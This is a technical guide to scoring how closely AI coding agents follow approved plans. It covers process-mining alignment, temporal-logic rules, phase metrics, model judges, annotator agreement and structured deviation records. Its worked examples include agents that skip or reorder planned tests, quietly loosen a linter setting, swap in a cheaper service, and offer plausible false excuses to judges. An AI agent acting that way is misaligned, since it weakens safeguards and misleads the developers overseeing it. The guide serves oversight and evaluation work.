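Different deviations can carry different penalties. Van der Aalst and colleagues give the example of a skipped payment, which may deserve a much higher penalty than a skipped minor check. A team that worries about weakened safeguards could set the penalty for loosening the linter at 5. Run A's total penalty would then be 8 out of a possible 14, giving a score of 0.43. Unequal penalties can also determine which of two swapped steps is treated as out of place. If the penalty is 3 for skipping the test and 1 for skipping the patch, the alignment with the lowest total penalty matches the test and treats the patch as out of place. The team has to set the penalties before it sees any trajectories, because a suitable set can produce almost any ranking of two imperfect runs.

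If the evaluator aligns raw tool calls instead of grouping them, unplanned actions can greatly lower fitness. An agent that takes 40 actions, five of which match the plan's five steps, has a cost of 35 out of a worst case of 45, which gives a fitness of 0.22. Most of the other 35 actions may be file reads that nobody would object to. The evaluator can remove those reads from both the cost and the worst case by setting their cost to zero in advance.

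A fitness value is hard to interpret without its formula, because the choice of denominator also affects the score. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) uses a simpler formula, the number of matched moves divided by all moves. In its example, someone approved an order before the customer paid, but the process model puts approval after payment. The alignment has two matches and two mismatches, so the fitness is 2/4 = 0.5. The formula of van der Aalst and colleagues would give the same order 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Run A scores 3/7 = 0.43 under the simpler formula instead of 0.6.

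#### Plans that allow more than one order

Alignment's main advantage over simple ordered matching is that the process model can contain choices, loops and steps that may happen in any order. The log is compared with whichever permitted sequence is closest. Suppose the evaluator decides beforehand that the test and the patch may come in either order. The closest permitted sequence to run A is then 1 3 2 4 5. Four steps match, so the alignment cost drops to 2 and the fitness rises to 0.8. The model can also include conditional steps, such as repairing failures if the suite fails. Finding the closest sequence is harder when the model has many branches, and van der Aalst and colleagues point to methods based on A*, an algorithm for finding shortest paths.

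The more a plan permits, the easier it is to follow. One of the process models that van der Aalst and colleagues examine has perfect fitness for all 1,391 expense claims but also permits absurd sequences in which someone makes the same decision five times in a row. "Investigate, fix, check" is a similarly permissive plan for a coding agent. Almost any bug fix would follow it, so a developer would learn very little from a fitness of 1.

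Average fitness can also be high when most runs deviate from the model. Another model in the same article allows only one sequence, and 455 of the 1,391 claims follow it exactly. Its fitness is still 0.8 because the other claims share most of its steps. Reports should therefore give the share of runs with no mismatches alongside the average.

### Conformance rules for language-model agents

Alignment assumes that every event is already labeled with its activity. Business software records these labels, but a coding agent can change the same file with an editing tool, a shell command or a short script. Work that applies conformance checking to language models has mostly avoided this problem by choosing settings with clear labels or by first sorting the text into categories. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025), for example, sorts mathematical reasoning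 into 20 activities, such as starting the problem and justifying a step, aligns the result with a reference trace, and uses the agreement as a training reward.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, apply the idea to agents that call tools. In place of a complete sequence, they check a set of separate rules written in a form of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. Their example G(search → F cite) means that at every point (G), if the agent searches, then at some later point (F) it cites. The score depends on the weights of the rules:

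compliance = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

The date-parser plan could become six rules of equal weight. The table shows the results of applying them to run A and to an agent that does nothing.

| Rule | Run A | Idle agent |
|---|---|---|
| No edit comes before the agent has read the parser and its callers | Kept | Kept |
| The agent writes a new test | Kept | Broken |
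| No edit to the parser comes before the new test | Broken | Kept |
| The agent edits the parser | Kept | Broken |
| A run of the full suite follows every edit to the parser | Broken | Kept |
| The agent adds a changelog entry | Broken | Broken |

Run A and the idle agent both score 0.5. In standard logic, a rule about every edit holds when there are no edits, so the idle agent satisfies three rules by doing nothing. The evaluator can fix this by making each order rule require both events, for example "the agent edits the parser, and it wrote the new test first". The idle agent then scores 0 and run A still scores 0.5.

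Elkoussy and Perez derive their rules from a correct trace and group them into six layers: which branch the agent takes, arguments copied from the prompt, the overall order of calls, the order within pairs of calls, the number of calls, and exact arguments, including values the agent had to compute. The last layer concerns correct execution more than adherence. An early arithmetic mistake would make many later arguments wrong, so Elkoussy and Perez give that layer a low weight and put about 73% of the total on order and call counts. They found that the same failures tended to violate rules in both order layers, so swapping two calls can lower an agent's score twice.

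The tools in this benchmark have names like `tool_a` and do integer arithmetic, so their calls need no interpretation. The scores therefore don't show how well the approach would work on a code repository, where checking a rule such as "the agent edits the parser" requires a program to label the calls.

One advantage of separate rules is that software can check some of them during the run. Before each tool call, Elkoussy and Perez's system adds the proposed call to the trajectory so far and tests whether it would definitely break a rule. This could have stopped the parser edit in run A, since no test existed yet. The mildest version that blocks calls warns the agent, then lets the call through if the agent repeats it exactly. Software can't check the changelog rule this way, because the agent may still write the entry at any point before the run ends. Scores from runs with blocking describe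 the agent and the blocker together, so Elkoussy and Perez also score runs where the agent works unaided.

When they train a model, they add a reward based on edit distance, the total weight of the edits needed to turn the agent's calls into the correct ones. A missing, extra or different call adds 1, and the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5. Run A's step 4 fits the last case well, since the agent ran the test command on one test instead of the suite. If each event counts as one call, run A's distance is 3.5. The reward is e raised to minus the distance, which is 0.03 for run A and only 0.37 for a run with a single extra call. A reward that falls this steeply may be useful in training, where it is one of three, but as a reported score it would make most imperfect runs look alike.

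### Scoring phases instead of steps

Liu and colleagues avoid step-by-step matching altogether. They label each action with the letter of its phase and compare the letters with the standard plan, N R P V. The labelling rules are simple enough for a program:

| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Inspecting files or directories | Navigation (N) |
| Creating or running a new test before any edit to the application code | Reproduction (R) |
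| Editing the application code | Patch (P) |
| Creating or running a new test after the patch | Validation (V) |
| Running the repository's existing tests | Regression testing, outside the standard plan |
| Anything else, such as checking dependencies | General |

When an agent runs Python code directly from the command line, the program checks it for signs of a test, such as assertions or an import of the testing library pytest.

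Four formulas turn the letters into scores:

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Plan phase compliance (PPC) | planned phases that occur ÷ planned phases |
| Plan order compliance (POC) | largest number of phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order ÷ planned phases |
| Plan phase fidelity (PPF) | planned phases ÷ (planned phases + kinds of extra phase that occur) |
| Plan compliance (PC) | cube root of PPC × POC × PPF |

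To compute POC, the program lists the step at which each planned phase first occurs and finds the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest selection of those numbers that rises from left to right. Later returns to a phase don't affect POC, so an agent may patch again after validating.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the metrics with three SWE-agent trajectories. In the first, the agent opens the faulty file, writes and runs a test that reproduces the bug, edits the file, validates the patch with a fuller test, edits again for special cases and reruns the test. Its steps are coded N R R P V V V P V, and all four scores are 1. In the second, the agent spends four steps on reproduction before it looks at the code. The phases N, R, P and V first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The edit at step 8 failed, but it still counts as the first patch action. The longest increasing subsequence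 of these step numbers has three terms (for example, 1, 8, 10), so POC is 3/4. PPC is 1, and if no extra phase occurs, PC is the cube root of 0.75, about 0.91.

The third trajectory is the run that went from reading to patching to submission. Two of the four phases occur, so PPC is 0.5. POC is also 0.5, because a phase that never occurs can't be part of the rising selection. With no extra phases, PC is 0.63.

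#### What the phase scores reward and penalize

The third trajectory shows that a missing phase lowers both PPC and POC, even when everything the agent did was in order. With four phases, leaving one out lowers PC to 0.83, while doing all four with one out of place lowers it only to 0.91. To measure order separately, an evaluator can divide by the number of planned phases that occurred. The third trajectory would then score 1 for order, which describes it better. POC can never exceed PPC, so comparing them is also a quick check on the scoring code. In Liu and colleagues' results for the plan without validation, DeepSeek-V3's resolved runs have a PPC of 0.72 and a POC of 0.77, so the two figures may be swapped.

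The labels also restrict what POC can detect. A new test is labelled by whether it comes before or after the first patch, so reproduction always precedes the patch and validation always follows it. Under the standard plan, only navigation can be out of order. An agent that patches first and tests afterwards appears to have skipped reproduction. One of Liu and colleagues' settings puts the reproduction test after the patch. A plan like that needs a different labelling rule, because otherwise an agent that follows it will appear to have skipped a phase.

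Run A's new test came after the patch, so its letters are N P V V, followed by the linter edit. Three of the four phases occur, in order, so PPC and POC are both 0.75. Both scores therefore treat the swap as a missing phase, while the other measures treat it as an order problem.

That leaves the linter edit, which is a General action because a linter setting isn't application code. If General actions don't count as a phase, PPF is 1 and PC is about 0.83. If they do, PPF is 4/5 and PC is about 0.77. The more likely PC is 0.83, although the paper's explanation of PPF suggests that any action outside the plan should count. When Liu and colleagues added regression testing to the plan, PPF was 1.00 for all four models, on both resolved and unresolved tasks. That would be surprising if every dependency check counted as an extra phase.

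Run B scores lower than it should because the agent loses points for carrying out steps 4 and 5, which its own plan required. All four phases occur in order, but running the existing suite counts as an extra phase under the standard plan, so PPF is 4/5 and PC is about 0.93. If General actions count, the changelog entry is a second extra phase, which lowers PPF to 4/6 and PC to 0.87.

The problem comes from applying one plan's phases to another plan. Liu and colleagues change the expected phases whenever they change the instructions, and the formulas work for any set of phases. For the date parser, the evaluator could use six phases: navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, run the existing tests, and update the changelog. Run B then scores 1. In run A, only three of the six occur, which gives PPC and POC of 0.5 and a PC of 0.63, or 0.60 if the linter edit counts. The gap between the runs grows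 from about 0.10 to 0.37. However, scores based on different sets of phases are not comparable.

PPF counts each kind of extra phase once, however many actions the agent takes in it. An agent that runs the existing suite once and an agent that runs it fifty times both get 0.8. If General counts as a phase, it covers everything from checking the Python version to loosening the linter, and doing one of these things lowers the score as much as doing all of them. A reviewer therefore can't tell from PPF whether the unplanned actions were numerous or risky.

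Liu and colleagues chose a geometric mean for PC so that strength in one metric would not make up for weakness in another. This works only partly. A zero in any metric makes PC zero, but high scores can still partly offset a milder fault, and different faults can produce the same PC. An agent that carries out all four phases in order but also enters three extra kinds of phase has a PPF of 4/7 and a PC of 0.83, the same PC as run A, where the agent never reproduced the bug. Reports should therefore give PPC, POC and PPF separately.

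### Both runs under every measure

For the developer who approved the date-parser plan, coverage and ordered matching are the best place to start, along with the alignment's list of unplanned actions. All three compare the agent's work with the five steps the developer read, and the first two together distinguish missing work from work done in the wrong order. The phase metrics are better suited to research that compares many models on one standard workflow, where nobody has time to write evidence rules for each plan.

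Figures in brackets show the effect of the main alternative choice. In the coverage and position rows, that choice is to give credit for the half-finished step 4. In the ordered matching and alignment rows, it is to leave that step unmatched. In the phase rows, it is to count General actions as an extra phase.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.60 (0.70) | 1.00 | Finding out how much of the plan the agent carried out |
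| Position by position | 0.20 (0.40) | 1.00 | Fixed scripts with one command per step and no others allowed |
| Ordered matching | 3 of 5, fail (2 of 5, fail) | 5 of 5, pass | Checking that the agent kept the approved order, with extra actions allowed |
| Alignment fitness, unit costs | 0.60 (0.40) | 1.00 | Listing skipped steps and unplanned actions; plans with permitted alternatives |
| Matched moves ÷ all moves | 0.43 (0.25) | 1.00 | A simpler summary of the same alignment |
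| Six temporal rules, equal weights | 0.50 | 1.00 | Plans where a few ordering rules matter most; checks during the run |
| PPC, standard phases | 0.75 | 1.00 | Seeing whether a kind of work is missing |
| POC, standard phases | 0.75 | 1.00 | Detecting late navigation, once PPC has shown what is missing |
| PPF, standard phases | 1.00 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.67) | Seeing whether the agent did kinds of work outside the plan |
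| PC, standard phases | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.93 (0.87) | Comparing models that received the same standard plan |
| PC, six phases from this plan | 0.63 (0.60) | 1.00 | Comparing runs that share this plan |

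## Using a model as judge, and checking any measure against people

All of these rules rely on a program to recognize which step an action carries out. This is fairly easy for the date-parser plan, since a new test, a changelog entry and a test command all leave distinctive traces. It would be harder if the plan also included the step "simplify the handler", the block of code that deals with the parser's errors. If the program accepts any edit to the handler, an agent passes even when it makes the handler more complicated. If the program counts lines, an agent can pass by squeezing ten readable lines into one unreadable one. Someone has to read the old code and the new code to find out whether the handler became simpler.

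A model judge can read the trajectory and tell whether the agent carried out a step, even if it did so in a way nobody anticipated. But the judge can misread a trajectory or score the same run differently the next day. It makes sense to keep rule-based checks for steps that leave clear traces, use the judge for the rest, and compare both with human judgments.

### What the judge reads and returns

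Oota and colleagues give their judge the user's goal, the declared plan and the trajectory with its tool outputs. The judge splits the plan into steps, looks for evidence of each one, and lists the steps that the agent completed, partly completed or left out. Only then does it give a score. Jia and colleagues also make the judge cite the logged operation behind each complaint, so that a person can look it up. For the handler step, a useful verdict might read:

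| Part of the verdict | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | Action 14 removes two of the handler's three branches |
| Evidence against | Action 17 puts one of them back after a test fails |
| Verdict | Done: two branches remain, and the handler catches the same errors |

The evaluator still has to write down beforehand what counts as simpler, in this case catching the same errors with fewer branches. Otherwise the judge will apply its own standard of simplicity, which may change from run to run.

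As in the evidence table for the date parser, the judge should accept actions and their outputs as evidence, not the agent's claims. The log may also include attempted actions that never ran. *Behavior scoring vs output scoring for coding agents* (2026) describes a small test by Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation software. A coding agent had to find code with a vector search tool, which looks for code related to a query, instead of commands such as `grep`, which search for exact text. In one set-up, software blocked the forbidden commands before they ran. The judge at first counted the blocked attempts as violations and scored that set-up at 53%, while a simple program scored the same runs at 100%. When checking whether an agent followed its plan, a judge can make the opposite error and count a blocked attempt to run the test suite as having run it.

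Long trajectories may not fit in the judge's context. Jia and colleagues had to strip repeated messages from theirs. An evaluator who shortens a coding trajectory has to keep the evidence for every step, including the last lines of a test run, which often hold the result.

Both groups score adherence from 0 to 3. Oota and colleagues define each score separately. A 3 means the agent completed all or nearly all the important steps, and a 2 means it followed most of the plan but omitted or only partly completed something meaningful. A 1 means it followed a small part of the plan, and a 0 means it did not meaningfully follow the plan. Jia and colleagues define 0 and 3 but use one description for both 1 and 2. When they compared the judge's scores with people's, much of the disagreement was between 1 and 2, so they merged those scores for one of their accuracy figures.

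A single score also loses detail. An agent that skips only the changelog and one that skips nothing could both get a 3 for completing "nearly all" of the plan. The evaluator should keep the verdict for each step, and can then calculate coverage without asking the judge for a total.

### How two adherence prompts treat the same run

The shared scale hides large differences in what the two groups ask their judges to penalize.

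| Situation | Jia and colleagues | Oota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra actions | No exemption for harmless ones; unexplained new actions are part of the description of a 0 | The judge ignores them unless they replace a step or prevent it |
| Steps out of order | They lower the score unless the agent gives an explicit reason | The judge scores completion; a separate measure covers order |
| A justified departure from the plan | Full marks are possible if the agent explains it and an unforeseen external factor caused it | A missing step stays missing unless the agent formally revises the plan |
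| Replanning | The judge compares each stretch of the run with the version then in force | The judge uses the active plan and ignores steps that a valid revision replaced |
| A step done badly | Full marks require the agent to complete each step correctly | The judge must not score correctness |

Suppose the agent in Run A explained none of its departures from the plan. Its three finished steps and one half-finished step fit a 2 under Oota and colleagues' rubric, but its reversed steps, missing changelog and unexplained linter edit best fit a 0 under Jia and colleagues' rubric. An actual judge might give a score one point away from either, but a 2 from one prompt is not comparable to a 2 from the other.

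The prompts also differ on justified deviations. Suppose the agent in run B looks for the changelog, finds that the repository has none, and says so before it stops. Jia and colleagues' judge could still give full marks, because the agent explained the omission and had no control over the cause. Their prompt is not entirely clear on this, though, because it also counts any omission of a required sub-task as a failure of adherence. Oota and colleagues' judge would mark the step as unfinished.

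If explanations can raise the score, the judge has to read the agent's account of its own behaviour, and a plausible but false excuse might raise the score too. The evaluator can limit this by accepting an explanation only when a tool output supports it. For example, if the agent's explanation for skipping a changelog update is that there is no changelog, a directory listing that shows none would be enough.

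DeepEval offers a mode that directly penalizes extra actions. Its judge scores whether the agent carried out every step in order (half the weight), whether it took any major action outside the plan (a quarter), and how strictly it followed the plan overall (a quarter). If taking such an outside action scores 0 on the second item, an agent that completes all five date-parser steps and then reformats an unrelated file can score at most 0.75. Oota and colleagues' judge could give the same run full marks.

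For a developer who approved a plan, Oota and colleagues' treatment of extra actions is the better basis for a score, because it doesn't mark an agent down for opening one more file. But the judge should list the extra actions separately, or the developer will miss the loosened linter.

### Choosing the judge and dividing its work

Oota and colleagues never let a model judge its own runs. Gemma-4-26B judged the runs of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, and DeepSeek-V4 judged Gemma's. This precaution makes sense because a model that counts one new test as the whole suite while coding may well make the same error when judging. They did not measure how much difference the precaution makes.

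Scores from two different judges may not be on the same scale, so Oota and colleagues don't pool them. This leaves Gemma's scores out of any direct comparison with those of the other two models. A team comparing several agents should use one judge model that powers none of them.

The judge should also score only one property per call. If a single prompt asks whether the plan was good and whether the agent followed it, a poor plan may lower the adherence score, or a successful result may raise both scores. Separate calls let the evaluator withhold information that is irrelevant to the property being scored, such as whether the final patch passed.

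Jia and colleagues provide some evidence for dividing the judging among specialized judges. Their six specialized judges together found 267 of 281 errors in the test trajectories, while one general judge found at most 154, even with a description of how the agent was built. The six judges found 81% of the minor errors, and the general judge found no more than 30%. But six judges get six chances to notice each error, and their prompts contained examples from the same kind of agent. A fairer comparison would give the general judge six attempts and similar examples. The count also leaves out false alarms, which accumulate when the judges' findings are combined.

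The adherence and plan-quality judges agreed on which trajectories had problems barely more often than chance. This could be because adherence and plan quality are distinct, but unreliable judges would also disagree.

### How accurate the published judges are

Jia and colleagues tested their judges on 59 trajectories from TRAIL/GAIA, in which agents search the web to answer research questions. Annotators had marked 281 errors in these trajectories. Jia and colleagues assigned each error to one or more of their measures, including 65 to plan adherence and 14 to plan quality. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model.

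| Statistic | Adherence judge | Plan-quality judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.523 | 0.370 |
| Recall | 0.892 | 0.714 |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.917 | 0.672 |
| Same score as a person, with 1 and 2 merged | 86.4% | 69.5% |
| Agreement across five repeated runs | 0.827 | 0.628 (0.814 after prompt optimization) |

#### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of known errors that the judge found, which was 58 of 65 for adherence. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that were right, which was only about half for adherence.

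Jia and colleagues point to the small number of adherence errors, and they also think the figure understates the judge's precision. When they read the trajectories, they found that the judges had flagged real errors that the annotators had missed. A comparison with the annotations would count those flags as false positives.

That fits poorly with the published numbers, though it is a good reason to expect higher precision in practice. Precision, recall and accuracy together imply 58 correct flags, 53 wrong flags, 7 misses and 163 errors that the adherence judge rightly left to other judges. These add up to 281, the number of annotated errors, so the count can't include errors missing from the annotations. The 53 wrong flags therefore seem to be known errors, such as a badly chosen tool, that people had assigned to other measures.

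Those flags might help someone looking for anything that went wrong, but they would make a count of deviations far too high, because the judge flagged nearly one error of another kind for every deviation it found. The problem was smaller for serious errors, with precision of 0.75 for those that annotators rated high-impact and 0.26 for medium-impact ones. Jia and colleagues suggest using this judge for debugging, with a person reviewing every flag, which suits a judge that finds most errors but raises many false alarms.

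#### Agreement with human scores

The judge's scores for whole trajectories had a correlation of 0.917 with people's scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. A high correlation does not show that the scores match, because a judge that always scored one point below a person would have a correlation of 1. It is therefore useful to measure how often the scores match as well. Agreement was also high here, with 86.4% of scores matching when the middle scores were merged and 98.3% falling within one point of each other on the full scale.

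The judge's scores can match people's scores well even when half its flags are wrong. For example, if an agent ignores its plan, both the judge and a person will give it a 0, even if three of the judge's flags are mistaken. The overall score is therefore more trustworthy than the individual flags.

#### Agreement across repeated runs

Jia and colleagues ran each judge five times on every trajectory and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

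alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means identical scores in every run, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The plan-quality judge was the least consistent, at 0.628. Jia and colleagues then used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and favours versions whose scores vary less. The resulting prompts tended to have more detailed scoring criteria, and the plan-quality judge's alpha rose to 0.814.

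A consistent judge can still be wrong. The judge for execution efficiency had the highest alpha, 0.934, but gave the same merged score as a person on only 35.6% of the test trajectories. After optimizing a prompt for consistency, the evaluator needs to compare the judge's scores with people's scores again.

In another experiment, Jia and colleagues optimized the judges' prompts to find more errors. The plan-quality judge's recall rose from 52.4% with the handwritten prompt to 76.2% with the optimized one. These figures can't be compared with the 0.714 in the table, because another model decided which errors the judge had found, and that model was stricter than people. With the same prompt, the tool-call judge's recall was 96.9% when people checked it and 78.6% when the model did.

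All the adherence figures come from research agents, whose plans mostly consist of searching for and reading sources. Coding agents may be harder to judge, since one shell command can edit a file, run a test and filter the output. Anyone who uses an adherence judge on coding agents has to measure its accuracy on them.

### How far people agree with each other

Checking a measure against people assumes that people agree on the answer. Oota and colleagues asked two annotators whether each of 100 trajectories from ALFWorld household tasks had kept the structure of the declared plan. The annotators agreed on 71.

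Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' kappa was 0.35, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.55. Two people who answered at random, but said "yes" and "no" as often as these annotators did, would have agreed on about 55 of the 100 runs. The annotators' agreement was only about a third of the way from 55 to 100.

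One of the printed runs shows how people could disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. The plan is to put one pillow on the sofa and then fetch a second. The agent tries to take both pillows at once, puts the first on the sofa, and goes back for the second. One reader might say the early attempt to take the second pillow broke the planned order, while another might treat it as a harmless extra action.

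The rule-based verifier had a kappa of 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other, about the same as the annotators had with each other. This is only weak support for the verifier, because the annotators agreed too little to provide a firm answer to check it against. A measure could agree with them this well and still get many runs wrong. The comparison also did not test the model judge.

The researchers and the program agreed almost perfectly on the phase of single actions. Liu and colleagues sampled 20 coding trajectories from each of four models and took the first navigation, reproduction, patch and validation action from each trajectory, for 320 actions in total. Two of the researchers labelled the actions by phase without seeing the program's labels. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.99 across the two researchers and the program.

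These results are compatible because labelling an action is much simpler than judging a run. An annotator can label an edit to the application code as a patch without knowing the plan. To decide whether a run followed its plan, the annotator has to match every step to the actions, decide how to treat partial steps and detours, check the order, and then give a single yes or no. One disputed step can change that answer. If two people agreed on 95% of individual steps, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on every step of a six-step plan only about 74% of the time.

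Liu and colleagues' sample was also relatively easy to label. Every sampled trajectory must have contained all four phases to yield 320 actions, so runs that skipped one were left out. It also contained no actions that the program had put outside the four phases, such as changes to a linter setting. The figure of 0.99 supports the phase labels, but it doesn't show that people would agree on whether a coding agent followed its plan.

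### Validating a measure on your own runs

#### Choosing the runs

A team can validate a rule or a judge in the same way. The first step is to sample runs by the measure's outcome, for example 50 that it flagged for a deviation and 50 that it passed. If deviations are rare, a random sample may contain too few to show whether the measure catches them. Oota and colleagues sampled by the verifier's outcome and by model. Including both successful and failed tasks in each group will show whether the measure is biased toward agents that solved the problem.

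#### Labelling the runs

At least two people should then label the runs independently, without seeing the measure's result, the name of the model, or whether the final patch passed the hidden tests. Someone who knows that the patch worked may read an ambiguous step more generously. The labelers do need the test output that the agent saw, because it is the evidence for step 4 of the date-parser plan.

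The annotators first label each step of the plan "done", "partly done", "not done" or "can't tell", and note the action that supports the label. Then they judge whether the whole run followed the plan. In run A, both annotators might mark step 4 as partly done but disagree about whether that is enough to count as following the plan. The step labels show that they agree on what the agent did and disagree only about how to treat partial steps, which the team can settle with a written rule.

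#### Calculating agreement and errors

The team should report raw agreement and kappa for individual steps and for whole runs, both between the annotators and between the measure and each annotator. After the annotators have settled their disagreements, the team can count how often the measure flags a deviation that didn't happen (a false flag) and how often it fails to flag one that did (a miss). Overall accuracy can be high even when the measure misses every deviation. If 5% of runs contain a deviation, a measure that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

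Sampling by outcome makes recall look better than it is, so the team has to correct for it. Suppose the measure flagged 100 of 1,000 runs and passed the other 900, and people checked 50 from each group:

| | Runs checked | Deviations found by people | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs | 50 | 40 | 80 of 100 |
| Passed runs | 50 | 5 | 90 of 900 |

Precision is 40/50 = 0.80. The measure caught 40 of the 45 deviations in the sample, a recall of 0.89. Across all 1,000 runs, however, it caught about 80 and missed about 90, so its recall is only 80/170 = 0.47. That estimate is rough, because five misses among 50 passed runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%, which would put recall between 0.67 and 0.29. If missed deviations matter most, the team should check more of the passed runs.

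#### Revising the definitions

When people disagree about whether an agent followed a step, the definition of the step often needs revising. Braintrust's test shows how much a poor definition can distort a measure, although it covered one standing rule on 30 bug-fix tasks, not a whole plan. An early detector flagged any run that contained a search command. Seven of the nine runs it flagged were false alarms, and in five of those seven the agent had only filtered its own test output.

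The model judge agreed with this detector on 93% of runs, but it also repeated five of the seven mistakes. Both used the same bad definition, so their agreement made the definition look sound. Braintrust found the problem by reading the trajectories. Even after it corrected both scorers, they differed by 20 percentage points on one set-up because the written rule didn't cover borderline cases. Braintrust then added a table of fixed verdicts for such cases, and the scorers agreed on 89 of 90 runs. In the remaining run, the judge detected three permitted commands but missed a forbidden one.

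For the date-parser plan, a table of borderline cases could settle whether opening a caller without scrolling to the relevant function counts as reading it, or whether a suite that stops at the first failure counts as a full run. After each change, the team should rescore all the saved trajectories, which can be done without rerunning the agents. Then people should label some new runs, because the revised definitions may fit only the cases that prompted them. Jia and colleagues kept separate development and test sets for this reason, and the plan-quality judge's recall fell from 0.88 on the development set to 0.71 on the test set. The sets contained only 17 and 14 errors, so part of that drop may be chance.

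## Recording each deviation

Run A of the date parser has a coverage of 0.6 because the agent ran only some of the tests and never updated the changelog. Another agent could read the code, change the parser and update the changelog without writing or running any tests, and its coverage would also be 0.6. The developer could finish run A in a few minutes by running the existing test suite and adding a line to the changelog. The other run would leave the developer with no evidence that the fix works.

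A deviation record is a structured entry that describes one difference between the active plan and the agent's actions and points to the evidence. An evaluator can calculate a score from a set of records, but the score alone doesn't contain enough detail to reconstruct them.

### Five types of deviation

| Type | Definition | Example from the date parser |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The run contains none of the evidence that the step requires | The changelog has no new entry |
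| Partly done | The run contains some of the evidence but not all | The agent runs the new test but not the existing suite |
| Reordered | The agent carried out the steps in an order that the plan doesn't allow | The agent changes the parser before writing the test |
| Substituted | The agent did something else for the same purpose and left out the planned step | The agent describes the fix in the README, the project's introductory page, instead of the changelog |
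| Added | The agent did something that belongs to no step and replaces none | The agent loosens a linter setting |

Some events seem to fit two types of deviation, so the evaluator needs fixed rules to avoid recording them twice. For example, an alignment program lists a late step as both skipped and unplanned. If evidence of the step appears anywhere in the trajectory, the evaluator should merge the two entries into one "reordered" record. That record should name the two steps that switched order, as in "step 3 before step 2", because the trajectory doesn't show which one is out of place.

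A substitution can also look like an omission plus an addition. It counts as a substitution if the new action does the missing step's job. Users can learn about the fix from a note in the README, as they would have from the changelog entry, so the note is a substitution. Loosening the linter doesn't inform users of the fix, so the linter edit and the missing changelog entry need separate records. Substitutions are easy to miss when the result looks right. In an example from tianpan.co, the plan calls for version 2 of a search service, but the agent uses version 1, which is cheaper and returns similar results. To catch this, the evaluator has to compare the tool and its target with the plan, not just check the output.

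A step is partly done if the agent completed only part of it. For step 4, running one test counts as partly done, while running the linter instead of the tests counts as a substitution. If the test command crashes before any test starts, the step counts as omitted because the run contains none of the required output, but the record includes the attempt.

Added actions need a threshold, because almost every run includes extra file reads and version checks, and recording them all would make the linter edit hard to find. A workable rule is to record an added action only if it has an effect that outlasts the run, such as an edited file, an installed package or a message to another system. A temporary script that the agent deletes needs no record. The separate check on scope still covers reads of files or databases outside the authorized scope, even if they change nothing.

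An agent that skips a conditional step hasn't deviated from its plan if the condition never arose. The evaluator should mark that step "not triggered." *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, an article about a series of psychology experiments, lists some planned analyses that the researchers did not run for the same reason. The analyses were meant to explore significant effects, and the effects turned out not to be significant.

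Steps that need a person are harder to classify. GSD, an open-source workflow that instructs coding agents on how to carry out plans, requires the agent to stop when a tool needs a login and report the interruption as normal flow, not as a deviation. That works if the user logs in and the agent finishes the step. If the run ends at the login, the step is missing, and the record should give the login as the cause.

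### What goes into a record

A reviewer should be able to check a record without rereading the whole trajectory:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Plan version and step | The version in force when the agent acted, and the number of the step |
| Type | One of the five types |
| Planned | The wording of the step, copied from the saved plan |
| Done | What the agent did, in neutral words |
| Evidence | The numbers of the relevant actions, the code changes or the lines of output |
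| Stated reason | The agent's own words, and when it gave them |
| Authorization | Who allowed the deviation and when, or "none" |
| Recorded by | The agent, a program, a model judge or a person |
| Effect on later steps | Any later step that the deviation changed, blocked or made less informative |

The plan version matters because an action can depart from one version and follow the next. Psychologists have a similar practice for preregistrations, the research plans they file before collecting or analysing data. The deviation template in the Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* app includes an instruction to archive the finished record with a link to the preregistration.

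#### Decision logs and workflow summaries

The decision log in OpenAI's guide to plan files already records the reason, date and author of each decision. The guide also requires a section for surprises, where the agent supports each observation with evidence, ideally test output. A deviation record should include evidence too, so that a reader can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* keeps the plan in one file and the status and decisions in another, which serves as the audit log. The agent can then log a decision without editing the plan.

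Decision logs have a gap, though. An agent that forgets the changelog hasn't decided anything, so it has nothing to log.

GSD comes closer to a full deviation record. The agent ends each plan with a summary that includes a "Deviations from Plan" section. Each entry lists the problem, the task in which the agent found it, the rule that allowed the change, the fix, the files and the commit. If there were no deviations, the agent has to write that it executed the plan exactly as written. This is better than leaving the section blank because the evaluator can check an explicit claim, while a blank section could mean either that there were no deviations or that nobody looked for them.

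The GSD format suits added work better than omitted work. Its rules cover bugs, missing functions, obstacles and structural changes that the agent discovers, but they have no category for a planned step that the agent left out. An omission also leaves no commit to cite. The evidence for it is a search that found nothing, so the record should state what the evaluator searched, for example "all ten actions and the final code changes contain no edit to the changelog".

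#### Evidence from incomplete logs

An incomplete log is weak evidence that an agent did not do something. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a model to extract records of misalignment from 20,574 real coding sessions. They define misalignment as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. Each record contained a description, a confidence score and quotations with turn numbers. The researchers inspected 100 records and found that the model sometimes attributed failures to the agent even though those failures depended on files or tool calls missing from the log. It also flagged behaviour that differed from its own standard for a good agent, even when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction.

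Tang and colleagues then had a model check each record against its evidence, and only 16,118 of 29,896 passed. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% of them genuine. A model that drafts deviation records could make the same mistakes, such as recording a missing test when the plan never asked for one. Copying the planned step into the record helps prevent this, because a reported omission can be rejected if there is no step to copy.

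#### Open choices and timing

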